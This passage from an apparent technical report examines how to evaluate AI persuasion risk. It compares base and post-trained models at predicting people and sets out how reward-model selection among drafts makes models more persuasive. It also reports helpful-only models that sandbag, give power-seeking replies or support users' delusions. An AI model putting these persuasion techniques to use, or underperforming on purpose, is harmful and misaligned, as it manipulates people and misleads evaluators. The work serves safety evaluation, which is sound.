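*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding to conversation by having models predict the human side of dialogues. Base models were more accurate than instruction-tuned ones and kept more of the variety in how people talk, but they could wander off the subject or lose track of the person in a long exchange. A base model supervised by an instruction-tuned one did best. An attacker with both versions could combine them the same way.

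*HumanDec* (2026) found the opposite when it compared two base models with versions post-trained for making decisions. In both pairs, the post-trained version was better at predicting people's choices about images. Judging what is in a blurred photograph is far from persuasion, but the result shows that post-training doesn't always make a model worse at predicting people.

### How training by reward changes the probabilities

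Shapira and colleagues explain the loss with a formula from earlier research on reinforcement learning. If training by reward reaches its optimum, the new probability of an answer x is

π*(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

π0(x) is the probability before this training, r(x) is the reward for the answer, and β sets how heavily the training penalises drifting from the original model. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1.

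Suppose a base model gives 40% to "accept" and 60% to "reject", the reward is 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, and β is 0.5. The weight for "accept" is 0.4 × exp(2), or about 2.96, and the weight for "reject" is 0.6 × exp(0), or 0.6. Dividing 2.96 by the total of 3.56 gives a new probability of about 83% for "accept". If people in this position actually accept 40% of the time, the base model was right, and training has made it wrong about both the percentage and the more common choice.

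Post-training may bias a model's predictions of how people bargain, even though no developer rewards it for accepting offers in a bargaining game. The idea is that raters prefer cooperative, fair and polite replies, and that this preference also affects the model's predictions of what other people will do. The model then assigns too little probability to bluffing and retaliation.

This fits a check that Binz and colleagues made. They found that post-trained models' top answers matched people's actual choices less often. The loss therefore didn't come only from post-trained models giving more extreme probabilities, since pushing 60% up to 95% and changing nothing else would have left the top answer the same. A reward can cause this loss by changing which answer comes out on top, as in the example.

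The simplest version of the formula can't fully explain the results, though. If the same reward applies to an offer that people accept only 10% of the time, the prediction rises to 45%. That is far too high but still well below the 83% for the better offer, so the model would still rank the two offers correctly. Yet the correlation for Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, fell from 0.39 to −0.27 in bargaining after post-training, which means people were, if anything, somewhat less likely to accept the offers it rated as more acceptable. For the ranking to reverse, the effective reward has to differ between offers. Training may, for instance, favour rejecting an unfair split that a real person would take before the money shrinks further.

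### Results from each stage of training

The formula describes only training by reward, but instruction tuning may do as much damage or more. Evidence on this is scarce because few developers release a checkpoint from every training stage, as *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) points out. The fully open OLMo models are the main exception.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-2 at each stage as part of a comparison of 45 models. The benchmark combines 20 datasets on opinions, moral choices, gambles and other behaviour, and measures how well a model predicts the way a group of people divided over the options. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than giving every option the same probability.

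| OLMo-2 size | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Instruction tuning lowered the score at every size. Part of that drop may come from a change of method, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' next-token probabilities but asked the other models to state percentages. The later columns are easier to compare because they all use stated percentages. Preference training lowered the smallest model's score but raised the middle one's by 30 points. Learning which replies raters prefer probably did not teach the model how survey respondents divide. More likely, the instruction-tuned checkpoint already had much of this knowledge and failed to state it.

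Which post-training stage narrows a model's output most depends on the model's size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor of OLMo-2, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text at each step. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning cut it by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning cut it by only 14.9% and preference training by 25.6%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a checkpoint from just before preference training predicts people as well as the base model.

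### Hidden or lost

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training preserves a model's knowledge of people and only changes which behaviour the model expresses. They reason that a model that had forgotten this knowledge would do worse everywhere, whereas post-trained models do better on lotteries and one-shot games.

That rules out general damage but not selective loss. Post-training could strengthen a model's knowledge of textbook games while weakening its knowledge of grudges.

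Under the formula, anyone who knows the reward and β can fully recover the knowledge by dividing the 83% and 17% by the same factors to get back to 40% and 60%. In practice, nobody knows the effective reward for each decision, and a strong enough reward makes recovery very hard. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.5, offers that people accept 40% and 10% of the time would both end up near 100%, at 99.99% and 99.96%, and a small error in training or rounding could wipe out the difference.

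#### Asking for percentages

The best evidence that a model's knowledge of people survives post-training comes from asking for it in a different way. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on two tasks, using 59 questions from an American survey about the economy. In one task, each model answered every question 100 times as if it were a participant, and the researchers counted the answers. In the other, each model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option.

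The error was the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real survey. When the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model answered as a participant, its error was 27% for the base version and 43% for the post-trained one. When it stated percentages instead, the error was 22% for the base version and 19% for the post-trained one. The post-trained version was therefore worse at answering as people would, but it could still describe how a crowd would answer. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on stating percentages, had the lowest error at 14%.

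Hu and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. When they asked for percentages, post-trained models above about 10 billion weights generally beat their base models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2 points before post-training and 16.6 after. When they instead read the post-trained models' next-token probabilities, the scores were much worse, and many were below zero.

This weakens the case for a large loss, because Shapira and colleagues and Binz and colleagues both relied on token probabilities, and part of the gap they found may come from that way of measuring. Neither study asked post-trained models to state a percentage, so nobody knows whether doing so would close the gap in round 12 of the persuasion game. Survey questions stand alone, and Hu and colleagues deliberately left out tasks with several turns.

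Asking a model for percentages doesn't recover everything it knows, even in surveys. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved predictions most on questions where people agreed and worsened them where people were most divided. The base model tended to predict better when normalised entropy was above about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question means opinion was more evenly split than roughly 76 to 24. These are also the questions on which a campaign is most likely to look for people to persuade.

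#### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also test what a model knows with a probe, a small program trained to read information from the model's internal activity. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that when models gave personal advice, their internal activity reflected the kind of reply people would give more accurately than their actual replies did. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while the probe's accuracy showed no clear trend.

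The second result isn't about human behaviour, and the lack of a trend doesn't prove that all the information remained. But the two results together show that a model's output can get worse while the information behind it stays readable.

Getting that information back into the output is harder. In the study of advice, researchers tried to change the model's replies by directly adjusting its internal activity. One adjustment raised the share of cases in which the model challenged a user who needed it from 16% to 39%, but such changes did not reliably improve the advice.

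#### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting has not closed the gap between base and post-trained models in repeated games. Base models still led by 105 to 3 when both kinds of model were told to predict a participant's decision. That instruction should have helped post-trained models more if post-training had only given them the habit of answering as a polite assistant.

Binz and colleagues gave models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and psychiatric diagnoses. The benefit was practically zero (d = −0.02 to 0.02). We can learn little from this about whether post-training destroyed anything, because the facts did not help the base models either. But it does suggest that adding a voter's profile to the prompt may not make a model better at predicting that voter.

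Fine-tuning on human data can make a model better at predicting people. Centaur is a Llama model fine-tuned on Psych-101, the forerunner of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). On experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than the model it started from (d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). This gain is about two and a half times the average loss from instruction tuning.

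Binz and colleagues conclude that post-training can help or harm, depending on its goal. But Centaur started from a base model, so we can't use it to tell whether fine-tuning restores what post-training has suppressed. Centaur also scored lower than the ordinary post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B on the broader questions in *SimBench* (8.5 points against 16.6).

Experiments that start from post-trained models are more informative for someone with only the released weights. *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), a Princeton thesis, fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on human choices in one-shot games, which improved their predictions of how people play. When the models played the games themselves, they were generally less overconfident than before but did not adapt to each game's payoffs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general correction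 of extreme probabilities rather than from recovering what the models once knew about people.

*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that when instruction-tuned models are fine-tuned to predict each human action, small errors in single decisions can add up over a session until the overall pattern no longer looks human. The same could happen in persuasion over many rounds.

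The fairest test would fine-tune the base and post-trained versions on the same human data and check whether the difference between them remains. *HumanDec* did this for choices about images, and the gap usually narrowed. This shows that a difference before fine-tuning can be a poor guide to the difference afterwards. But the post-trained versions started ahead, so the result doesn't show that a post-trained model can catch up with a better base model.

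"Hides" is a fair word for what post-training does to survey knowledge, because a large post-trained model can still state most of it when asked. Nobody has yet run this test on repeated persuasion, so it is still a guess that post-training also hides what a model knows about long exchanges between a persuader and a target.

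## Whether better prediction of people makes a model more persuasive

Base models predict people better in some settings, but that alone doesn't show that they are the best guide to how well a model could manipulate people. That conclusion requires several further steps, and no published study appears to have tested all of them together. The largest study of AI persuasion supports one of these steps, but it also found large differences between models that a test of the base model would miss.

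### From forecasting a choice to changing it

The argument runs like this:

1. A base model predicts what people will do better than the post-trained model made from it, as Shapira and colleagues found in their persuasion game.
2. It also predicts better how the same person would respond to different messages.
3. Someone can use those predictions to find a stronger message. For instance, a post-trained model could write a dozen drafts and the base model could pick one.
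4. The chosen messages change more minds than the ones a post-trained model would have picked.

The research on games and psychology experiments supports only step 1. Step 2 is much harder, because predicting a reply is a different task from writing the message that changes it. A model can predict that a buyer will refuse to pay because the seller lied in the last three rounds, yet be unable to work out what the seller should say next.

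Suppose 65% of people would give money to a charity after reading its first appeal, and 75% would after reading its second. Model A predicts 70% for both, while Model B predicts 40% and 50%. Model A's predictions are much closer to the truth and would do better on the measure that Binz and colleagues used, but the charity can't use them to choose between the appeals. Model B's predictions are both 25 points too low, yet they correctly rank the second appeal higher. A constant error like Model B's wouldn't lower the correlations in the persuasion game, but those correlations compare different players with different histories, rather than different messages to the same player.

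We can also work out roughly how much a good predictor would add in step 3. If the true effects of the drafts follow a bell curve, sending the draft with the highest predicted effect gains, on average,

gain = r × σ × m(k)

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects of the drafts, σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and m(k) is the expected maximum of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. m(k) is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. If r is 0.3 and σ is 3 percentage points, choosing among 12 drafts gains about 1.5 points. Doubling either r, through a better predictor, or σ, through more varied drafts, would double that gain. If all the drafts are equally persuasive, even a perfect predictor gains nothing.

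### What Hackenburg and colleagues measured

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what makes models persuasive. Its three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in Britain, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for two to ten turns. The model had instructions to persuade them, usually with one of several strategies. Most people in the control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as dogs.

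A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The word "base" in the study's figures could easily mislead an evaluator, because it means only that a model had no training *for persuasion*. The open models labeled "base" had all received the same training in ordinary conversation, and the commercial ones were the versions their developers sold. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test any raw pretrained model, so their results don't show how persuasive one would be.

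| Change | Added persuasive effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more pretraining compute (estimated trend) | 1.59 |
| A hundred times more pretraining compute (estimated trend) | 3.19 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Training to imitate persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (could be chance) |
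| Reward model choosing each reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model choosing each reply, commercial models | 0.63 |

The trend for compute is clearest among the open models that had the same conversation training, where ten times more compute added 1.83 points. Among the models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.18 to 1.85. Differences in post-training may have hidden the effect of compute, or compute may matter less for these models.

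The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt and training. The average effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the policy. These conversations contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate.

These results all come from paid participants. People who aren't paid may not talk politics with a chatbot for nine minutes, the average length of these conversations. The comparisons between models probably carry over to other settings better than the effect sizes do.

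### Why the post-trained version matters

The comparison between the two GPT-4o releases is the strongest reason to test the version people will use. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the releases as equal in size and different only in post-training, although OpenAI's methods are not public. If they are right, both releases come from the same base model, and testing only that model would have missed the 3.50-point difference between them, which is slightly more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

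Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of an open model, Qwen1.5-72B: a base version they had trained for conversation themselves, and the developer's chat version. Their own version shifted attitudes by 6.26 points and the developer's by 8.68. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An evaluator who tested a base model after a little conversation training would have underestimated the persuasive effect of the developer's version by more than a quarter.

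#### Facts rather than knowledge of the listener

The most persuasive models made many factual claims. Across the prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the experiments' conditions, and 75% among commercial models. Prompts also change other aspects of a conversation, so these figures don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The correlation across prompts is also very uncertain (0.77, with a range from 0.09 to 0.99).

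Strategies that depend on understanding the listener did badly. Prompting the model to draw out the person's views before arguing made it 1.53 points less persuasive than simply prompting it to be persuasive, and prompting it to appeal to the person's moral values made it 0.78 points less persuasive. Models may just be bad at these strategies, which have worked for human canvassers. But if knowledge of people were the main limit on current models, we might expect strategies that use it to do better than a list of facts.

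The models' factual claims were often wrong. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. Yet telling a large Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they try to supply more of them. If so, the false claims are a by-product of a persuasive style rather than the reason it works.

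#### The small effect of personal information

The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversation, and none added as much as one point. They put the person's initial views in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and gave such details to the reward model.

This is evidence against the fear of messages tailored to each voter, but only weak evidence against the usefulness of prediction. People may respond to the same arguments in much the same way, as Hackenburg and colleagues think. If so, a model that can predict what persuades the average person needs little information about the individual. Models may also fail to use personal details, which barely helped even base models in the tests by Binz and colleagues.

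#### Persuasion without working out what the listener thinks

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this more directly with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Theory of mind is the ability to understand others in terms of what they believe and want. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target who lacks some of the facts to choose one of three policy proposals. Revealing two particular facts wins the game, but revealing all of them makes the target choose another proposal. The persuader therefore has to ask what the target knows and values before deciding what to say.

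When the target was a program that ignored rhetoric, o3 won 6% of games, below the 10% that the researchers set as chance, while people won 29%. When the researchers told the persuader what the target knew and wanted, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. So o3 could use information about the target but didn't get it by asking.

This weakness hardly mattered against human targets. When people played an assigned role, o3 won 51% of games without being told anything about the target, compared with 34% for human persuaders. When people acted on their own views, o3 won 43% and human persuaders won 37%. Neither difference is clearly more than chance, but o3 was no longer failing. In the role-playing games, it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game and stated 4.4 facts.

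These results show that a model can persuade people without first working out what they think, but better knowledge of the listener may still help. In the games where people acted on their own views, o3's success rose from 43% to 94% when it knew those views. That comparison rests on 41 games, after the researchers excluded more than half of all trials, and the difference was no longer significant under looser exclusion rules. The game also tested planning and asking questions, which are different skills from assigning accurate probabilities to people's choices. Moore and colleagues did not test a base model.

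### A reward model that predicts belief change

Hackenburg and colleagues also have the best evidence for the argument. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment to predict, at each point in a conversation, how far the listener's attitude would move. In the second experiment, a writer model produced 12 possible replies at each turn, the reward model scored them, and the listener saw the highest-scoring one.

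This raised the average effect of the open models by 2.32 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from 5.93 points to 8.97, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B went from 7.64 to 9.76. The weights of the models writing the replies did not change, so the whole gain came from choosing among replies they could already write. This is good evidence for step 3, because it shows that a predictor of the right kind makes a model more persuasive.

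Imitation worked much less well. Fine-tuning the same models on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations produced no clear improvement. One likely reason is that a single conversation is weak evidence of why someone changed their mind. Some people change their views a lot whatever they hear, so a model trained to copy "successful" conversations also copies ones that succeeded by luck. A reward model can average over thousands of conversations, including those that failed.

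The reward model seems to have learned more about what persuades people than a preference for replies with many facts. It increased the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation in the open models, but at 0.30 points per claim, that would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This calculation is rough because the rate comes from comparing prompts rather than replies.

#### Smaller gains in commercial models

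The reward model added only 0.63 points on average in commercial models. It had no measurable effect on them in the second experiment (−0.08 points, with a range from −1.05 to 0.88), but it added 0.80 points in the third, where it chose among 20 replies. GPT-4.5 gained the most, at 1.27 points, and the older GPT-4o gained the least, at 0.27.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from and means a smaller σ in the formula above. If we treat a conversation as a single choice, r × σ comes to about 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 for the commercial ones in the third experiment. We can't tell from the formula which of the two factors shrank. The reward model may also have been worse at judging replies from strong models, since most of the replies in its training data came from weaker ones.

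An attacker could probably get better results from this method. Each set of candidate replies came from one prompt with one strategy. Mixing drafts from several strategies would give more variety to choose from, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect it to work better.

#### What the reward model was made from

The reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a post-trained model. A much larger model therefore chose every reply for the 8-billion-parameter Llama that reached 8.97 points, and a laptop alone could not repeat the result. More importantly for choosing which version to test, a post-trained model became a useful predictor of belief change once it had the right data, so the base model was not needed for this.

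Besides the final change in attitude, the reward model learned to predict the listener's next reply, whether they would give a message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. The researchers added these tasks to stop the model from overfitting its training data. Predicting replies may therefore help a model predict persuasion, but the experiments did not compare reward models with and without these tasks.

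Starting from a base model might have produced a better reward model from the same conversations. It might also have made no difference, because 56,283 examples of what the reward model had to predict could outweigh any difference in what the two starting models had already learned.

### Simulated listeners in recent work

Several groups now use language models to simulate the listener, which lets them develop or select persuasive messages without paying thousands of participants. Base models could help persuaders in this way, since a more realistic simulated listener should give better feedback.

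Training against more varied listeners seems to make a model more persuasive. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compared persuaders trained against listeners who all updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence, with persuaders trained against a mixture of listeners who decided in different ways. The persuaders trained on the mixture changed beliefs more in cases they had not seen. They learned to anticipate counterarguments and to be more careful with weak evidence. But the test listeners were also simulated, so the persuaders may only have become better at persuading language models.

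A persuader trained on simulated listeners that give in too easily will learn tactics that fail on people, which is a serious problem for the whole approach. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models' scores for persuasiveness did not match human judgments well. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) warns that simulated listeners can be biased, drift from their intended behaviour and change with small differences in the prompt. According to *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), people resist for different reasons, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of being told what to do, and most simulations ignore this.

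The simulator in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) is an attempt to make the listener's changes of mind more explicit. It splits each message into separate points, updates a network of beliefs, and then writes the listener's next reply. The study also collected persuasion data from 171 people, which is useful for checking a simulator but too little to compare predictors.

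In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) use models as stand-ins for particular people to predict how effective each person will find a message. This is closer to choosing messages, but a message people find effective may not change them, since a smoker can call a warning powerful and still keep smoking.

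Base models could be useful here because they predict the human side of a conversation better than post-trained models do. None of these studies appears to have compared the two as listeners and then tested the resulting messages on people.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The method of Hackenburg and colleagues needs only a small change to test the argument. One writer model would produce 12 replies at every turn, and the researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four groups:

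- In the first group, the participant sees a reply picked at random.
- In the second, a predictor made from a base model picks the reply.
- In the third, a predictor made from the post-trained version of the same model picks it.
- In the control group, the participant talks about something non-political.

If the writer, prompts and issues are the same, a difference between the second and third groups could only come from the predictors. The writer should be an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B, because its replies vary enough for the choice among them to matter. A commercial model would be a useful second test, since a result for a weak writer may not hold for a strong one.

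Qwen2.5-72B would be a good source for the predictors. Its base version predicted human behaviour best among the models that Binz and colleagues tested, and its post-trained version is also available. The researchers would fine-tune both versions on the same conversations with measured changes in attitude. This could remove the difference between them, so the experiment should also include both versions without this fine-tuning. The researchers would show each of these two models the conversation with a candidate reply added, followed by the survey question, and calculate the expected rating from the probabilities it assigns to the possible ratings. They should also ask the post-trained model to state a predicted rating, because post-trained models often predict groups better that way.

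#### A cheaper first test

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers could test the predictors on the existing conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the persuasive strategies at random, so their average effects are known. If a predictor captures what persuades people, it should rank the fact-based strategy first and the one that begins with the listener's views last. One that captures only which people tend to agree with a policy would fail this test, however accurate its forecasts were. The raw conversations are not public, for privacy reasons, so the original researchers would have to run the test or give others access.

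#### How many participants it would take

The published standard errors imply that final ratings vary by about 15 points between people once we account for their initial ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 16 × 15² / δ²

participants. To guess at δ, suppose the post-trained predictor adds 2.32 points, as the reward model did. If the two predictors' ability to rank replies differed in the same proportion as Qwen2.5-32B's correlations in the persuasion game (0.33 against 0.24), the base-derived predictor would add 0.87 points more. Detecting this would take about 4,800 people in each group, well within the reach of a team that had 27,605 participants in its second experiment.

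The real difference could be much smaller, because Binz and colleagues measured only a slight average loss. Detecting a difference of 0.25 points would take about 57,600 people per group. But a difference that small would also matter little in practice, since telling a model to use facts and evidence added nine times as much.

#### What each result would mean

If the base-derived predictor chooses more persuasive replies than the post-trained one, evaluators should test the released version with a base-derived predictor choosing its replies, at least where attackers could get the base weights. If the two predictors do equally well and both beat a random choice, predicting belief change helps, but a post-trained model does it well enough that evaluators can leave the base model out of persuasion tests. If neither beats a random choice, the researchers should check how much the replies varied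 before concluding that prediction doesn't help.

The test on existing conversations would help explain a tie. If a base-derived predictor was no better at ranking the strategies, that would point to a failure at step 2, where the model has to use what it knows about people to predict how a message will affect them. If it ranked them better but using it still changed no more minds, the more likely explanation would be that the writer's replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter.

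## Preparing each version for a fair test

An evaluator can compare versions of a model fairly in two ways. One is to treat them identically, so that any difference in their scores comes from the versions themselves. This suits a study of what post-training does to a model. The other is to get the best performance out of each version, which may take an unusual prompt for the base model and weeks of further training for the released one. This is necessary for finding out how dangerous a version could be in someone's hands. Giving the base model a prompt written for a chatbot is unfair in both senses, because the prompt suits only the released version.

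### Giving a base model something to complete

A base model often doesn't answer a plain question, so Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt in the repeated games with an unfinished line in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The line contained the word "decision", a colon and an opening quotation mark, so the most natural next token was the decision itself. When they replaced this line with an unstructured ending, the probability that base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to under 10%.

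The models' knowledge of people was the same as before, but their output no longer gave a usable measure of it. Suppose a base model gives 6% to "yes", 2% to "no" and 92% to everything else. Rescaling the two answers to add up to 100% gives a 75% forecast of "yes" based on 8% of the model's probability. If a small wording change moves 3 percentage points from "yes" to an unrelated word, the forecast drops to 60%. An evaluator should report the probability on valid answers for every version and fix the prompt before looking at accuracy.

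Shapira and colleagues tried 14 wordings, and four of them produced too few usable pairs of models to analyse. One of those four was in natural language, which is probably what someone used to chatbots would write first.

Worked examples can serve the same purpose in tests where the model has to write. The evaluator puts a few complete conversations between a persuader and a listener in the prompt, followed by the start of a new one, and cuts off the output when the model begins to write the listener's part. A base model copies the length, tone and quality of the examples, so dull examples make its persuasion dull. In a prediction test, the model may also copy how often each answer occurs. If the listener says "yes" in four of five examples, its forecasts may drift towards "yes" regardless of the case. The evaluator should vary the examples and their order, take them from people and issues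 outside the test, and give them to the post-trained version too. Otherwise the base model may score better only because it was given examples.

A light chat-tuning is the better choice for long conversations with real people. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a range of open models, including a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and a Llama model with 405 billion, on the same 100,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a public collection. Because the post-training was the same, it could not explain the differences between the models.

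Such tuning turns the base model into a lightly post-trained one, which in the Qwen comparison was clearly less persuasive than the developer's own chat version. The tuning may also damage the ability the evaluator wants to measure, since instruction tuning lowered OLMo-2's scores for predicting how groups of people answer. It is safest to run prediction tests on the untouched base model and conversation studies on the tuned copy, then repeat the prediction tests on the copy to measure any loss from the tuning.

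Starting from a base model doesn't guarantee a version that never refuses. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned open base models on harmless transcripts about mathematics. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects, but some of them often refused harmful requests, even though nothing in the transcripts had taught them to. They probably learned this from pretraining text that contains chatbots' refusals.

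### Making a helpful-only version

A developer can leave safety training out of a side branch, or train the refusals out of a nearly finished version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it removed safeguards and other harmlessness training from its helpful-only snapshots, which could describe either method. Developers publish few details, and *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* could not explain the differences between the helpful-only models it tested because their training methods aren't public.

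The result depends on where the branch leaves the main training run. An early branch may miss the later reasoning training and do badly at running a campaign for weeks. A late branch keeps those skills but starts with more refusals to remove, and removing them can have side effects. Evaluators should therefore report where the branch began and what training the branch and the main run each received afterwards.

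The same researchers tested helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, along with two altered Qwen models, one of them called Jinx. They did not measure persuasion, so the last column below is inferred from the faults they found.

| Fault | Where it appeared | Likely effect on a persuasion test |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses some harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5 and, less often, Opus 4.5 | Capability looks too low |
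| Expresses regret when asked about a harmful reply | Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 | A long campaign may break down |
| Supports a user's delusions | Both Qwen models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 | The model may agree with listeners instead of moving them |
| Shows less sympathy to a user in distress | Many helpful-only versions | The model looks worse at winning trust |
| Gives harmful or power-seeking replies to harmless questions | Jinx often, Sonnet 4 and the other Qwen model less so | Attempt counts look too high |
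| Defends the Chinese government on sensitive topics | Both Qwen models | Results on some political issues are distorted |

In one test, a user mentioned a breakup or a death and then asked about something else. Standard models almost always expressed sympathy, while many helpful-only models just answered the question. A helpful-only model that has lost this sympathy could be a worse romance scammer than the released model. That could matter a lot, because Anthropic's higher threshold for harmful manipulation explicitly includes building relationships and exploiting trust. A system prompt that called for empathy restored some of the warmth, so evaluators should try one before concluding that the skill is missing.

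A helpful-only version may also be more persuasive. On Anthropic's chat site, Fable 5.1 was the most likely of Anthropic's recent models to acknowledge opposing views on political questions. Doing so could weaken a one-sided message, and a version with less training in this might not do it.

To find out which version is more persuasive, the evaluator can give both versions persuasive tasks that neither refuses, such as encouraging people to get a flu vaccine. If the helpful-only version does worse, its score on harmful tasks is probably too low to serve as an upper estimate.

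Developers can repair some of the faults. The researchers wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only character and trained models on conversations about it, instead of only on examples of compliance. These models showed less regret and misbehaved less on harmless questions, but they still often supported delusions. Adding invented documents about the character to the training also made models deliberately underperform much more often, which was a worse side effect.

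### Counting the refusals that remain

Evaluators usually use StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, to measure how far a model complies. It covers many kinds of harm, so a good result doesn't show that a version will comply with requests for influence campaigns. The evaluator should also count refusals in the persuasion test itself, with people or a grading model sorting transcripts into full compliance, half-hearted compliance and refusal.

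Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is not enough to identify refusals. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user kept asking Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model declined each time, but also described how someone could make such a list. A phrase search would count this as a clean refusal. It would also count a model as complying if it agreed to write a persuasive letter but produced a weak one full of caveats.

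Suppose a helpful-only version refuses in 20% of conversations and shifts attitudes by 8 points in the rest. If the refusals have no effect, the average across all conversations is 6.4 points. The evaluator should report both figures, but 8 could overstate the effect the model would have if it never refused, because it may refuse on the issues where people are hardest to move. At the least, the control group for the 8-point figure should cover the same mix of issues as the conversations that remain.

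There is no agreed limit for leftover refusals. In this example, removing them would raise the average by a quarter, which is enough to change a comparison between versions. With refusals in 5% of conversations, the increase would be only about a twentieth, and further training to remove them might do more harm than good.

### Building the strongest version and knowing when to stop

Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its dangerous-capability tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or keeping the best of several attempts. These techniques are easy to apply, and an evaluator should use them before any further training. For persuasion, that means trying several strategies in the prompt, including the instruction to use facts and evidence, which worked best in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

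Next, the evaluator should add selection among replies for almost every threat, because a capable API customer could do it without access to the weights. The evaluator should train the model itself for persuasion only when the attacker could do the same, through open weights, theft or a fine-tuning service. Adding a person who chooses and edits the drafts is also realistic, because few scammers would leave the model to work alone.

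These additions bring diminishing returns. In the earlier formula for selection, the expected maximum m(k) rises only from 1.63 for 12 replies to 1.95 for 24. With the rough estimate of 1.4 points for r × σ in open models, going from 12 replies to 24 adds about

1.4 × (1.95 − 1.63) ≈ 0.45 percentage points

and doubles the cost of writing the replies. For the commercial models, with an estimate of 0.4, it adds about 0.13 points. A more accurate scoring model or more varied drafts would probably be a better use of the money.

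A score that stops rising is good evidence of the limit of a model's ability only if the remaining failures come from a lack of skill. The evaluator has to read the failed transcripts and look for refusals, broken tools, formatting errors and conversations that ran out of turns, then fix these problems and run the test again. The score can also stop rising because it is near the maximum the test allows. Anthropic considered its influence-campaign test saturated after the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 came close to the maximum, so a better version of the same model could not have scored much higher.

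Searching for the best prompt creates a bias of its own. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts and reports the highest score, part of that score is luck. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of issues and participants, then measuring its score once on a different set.

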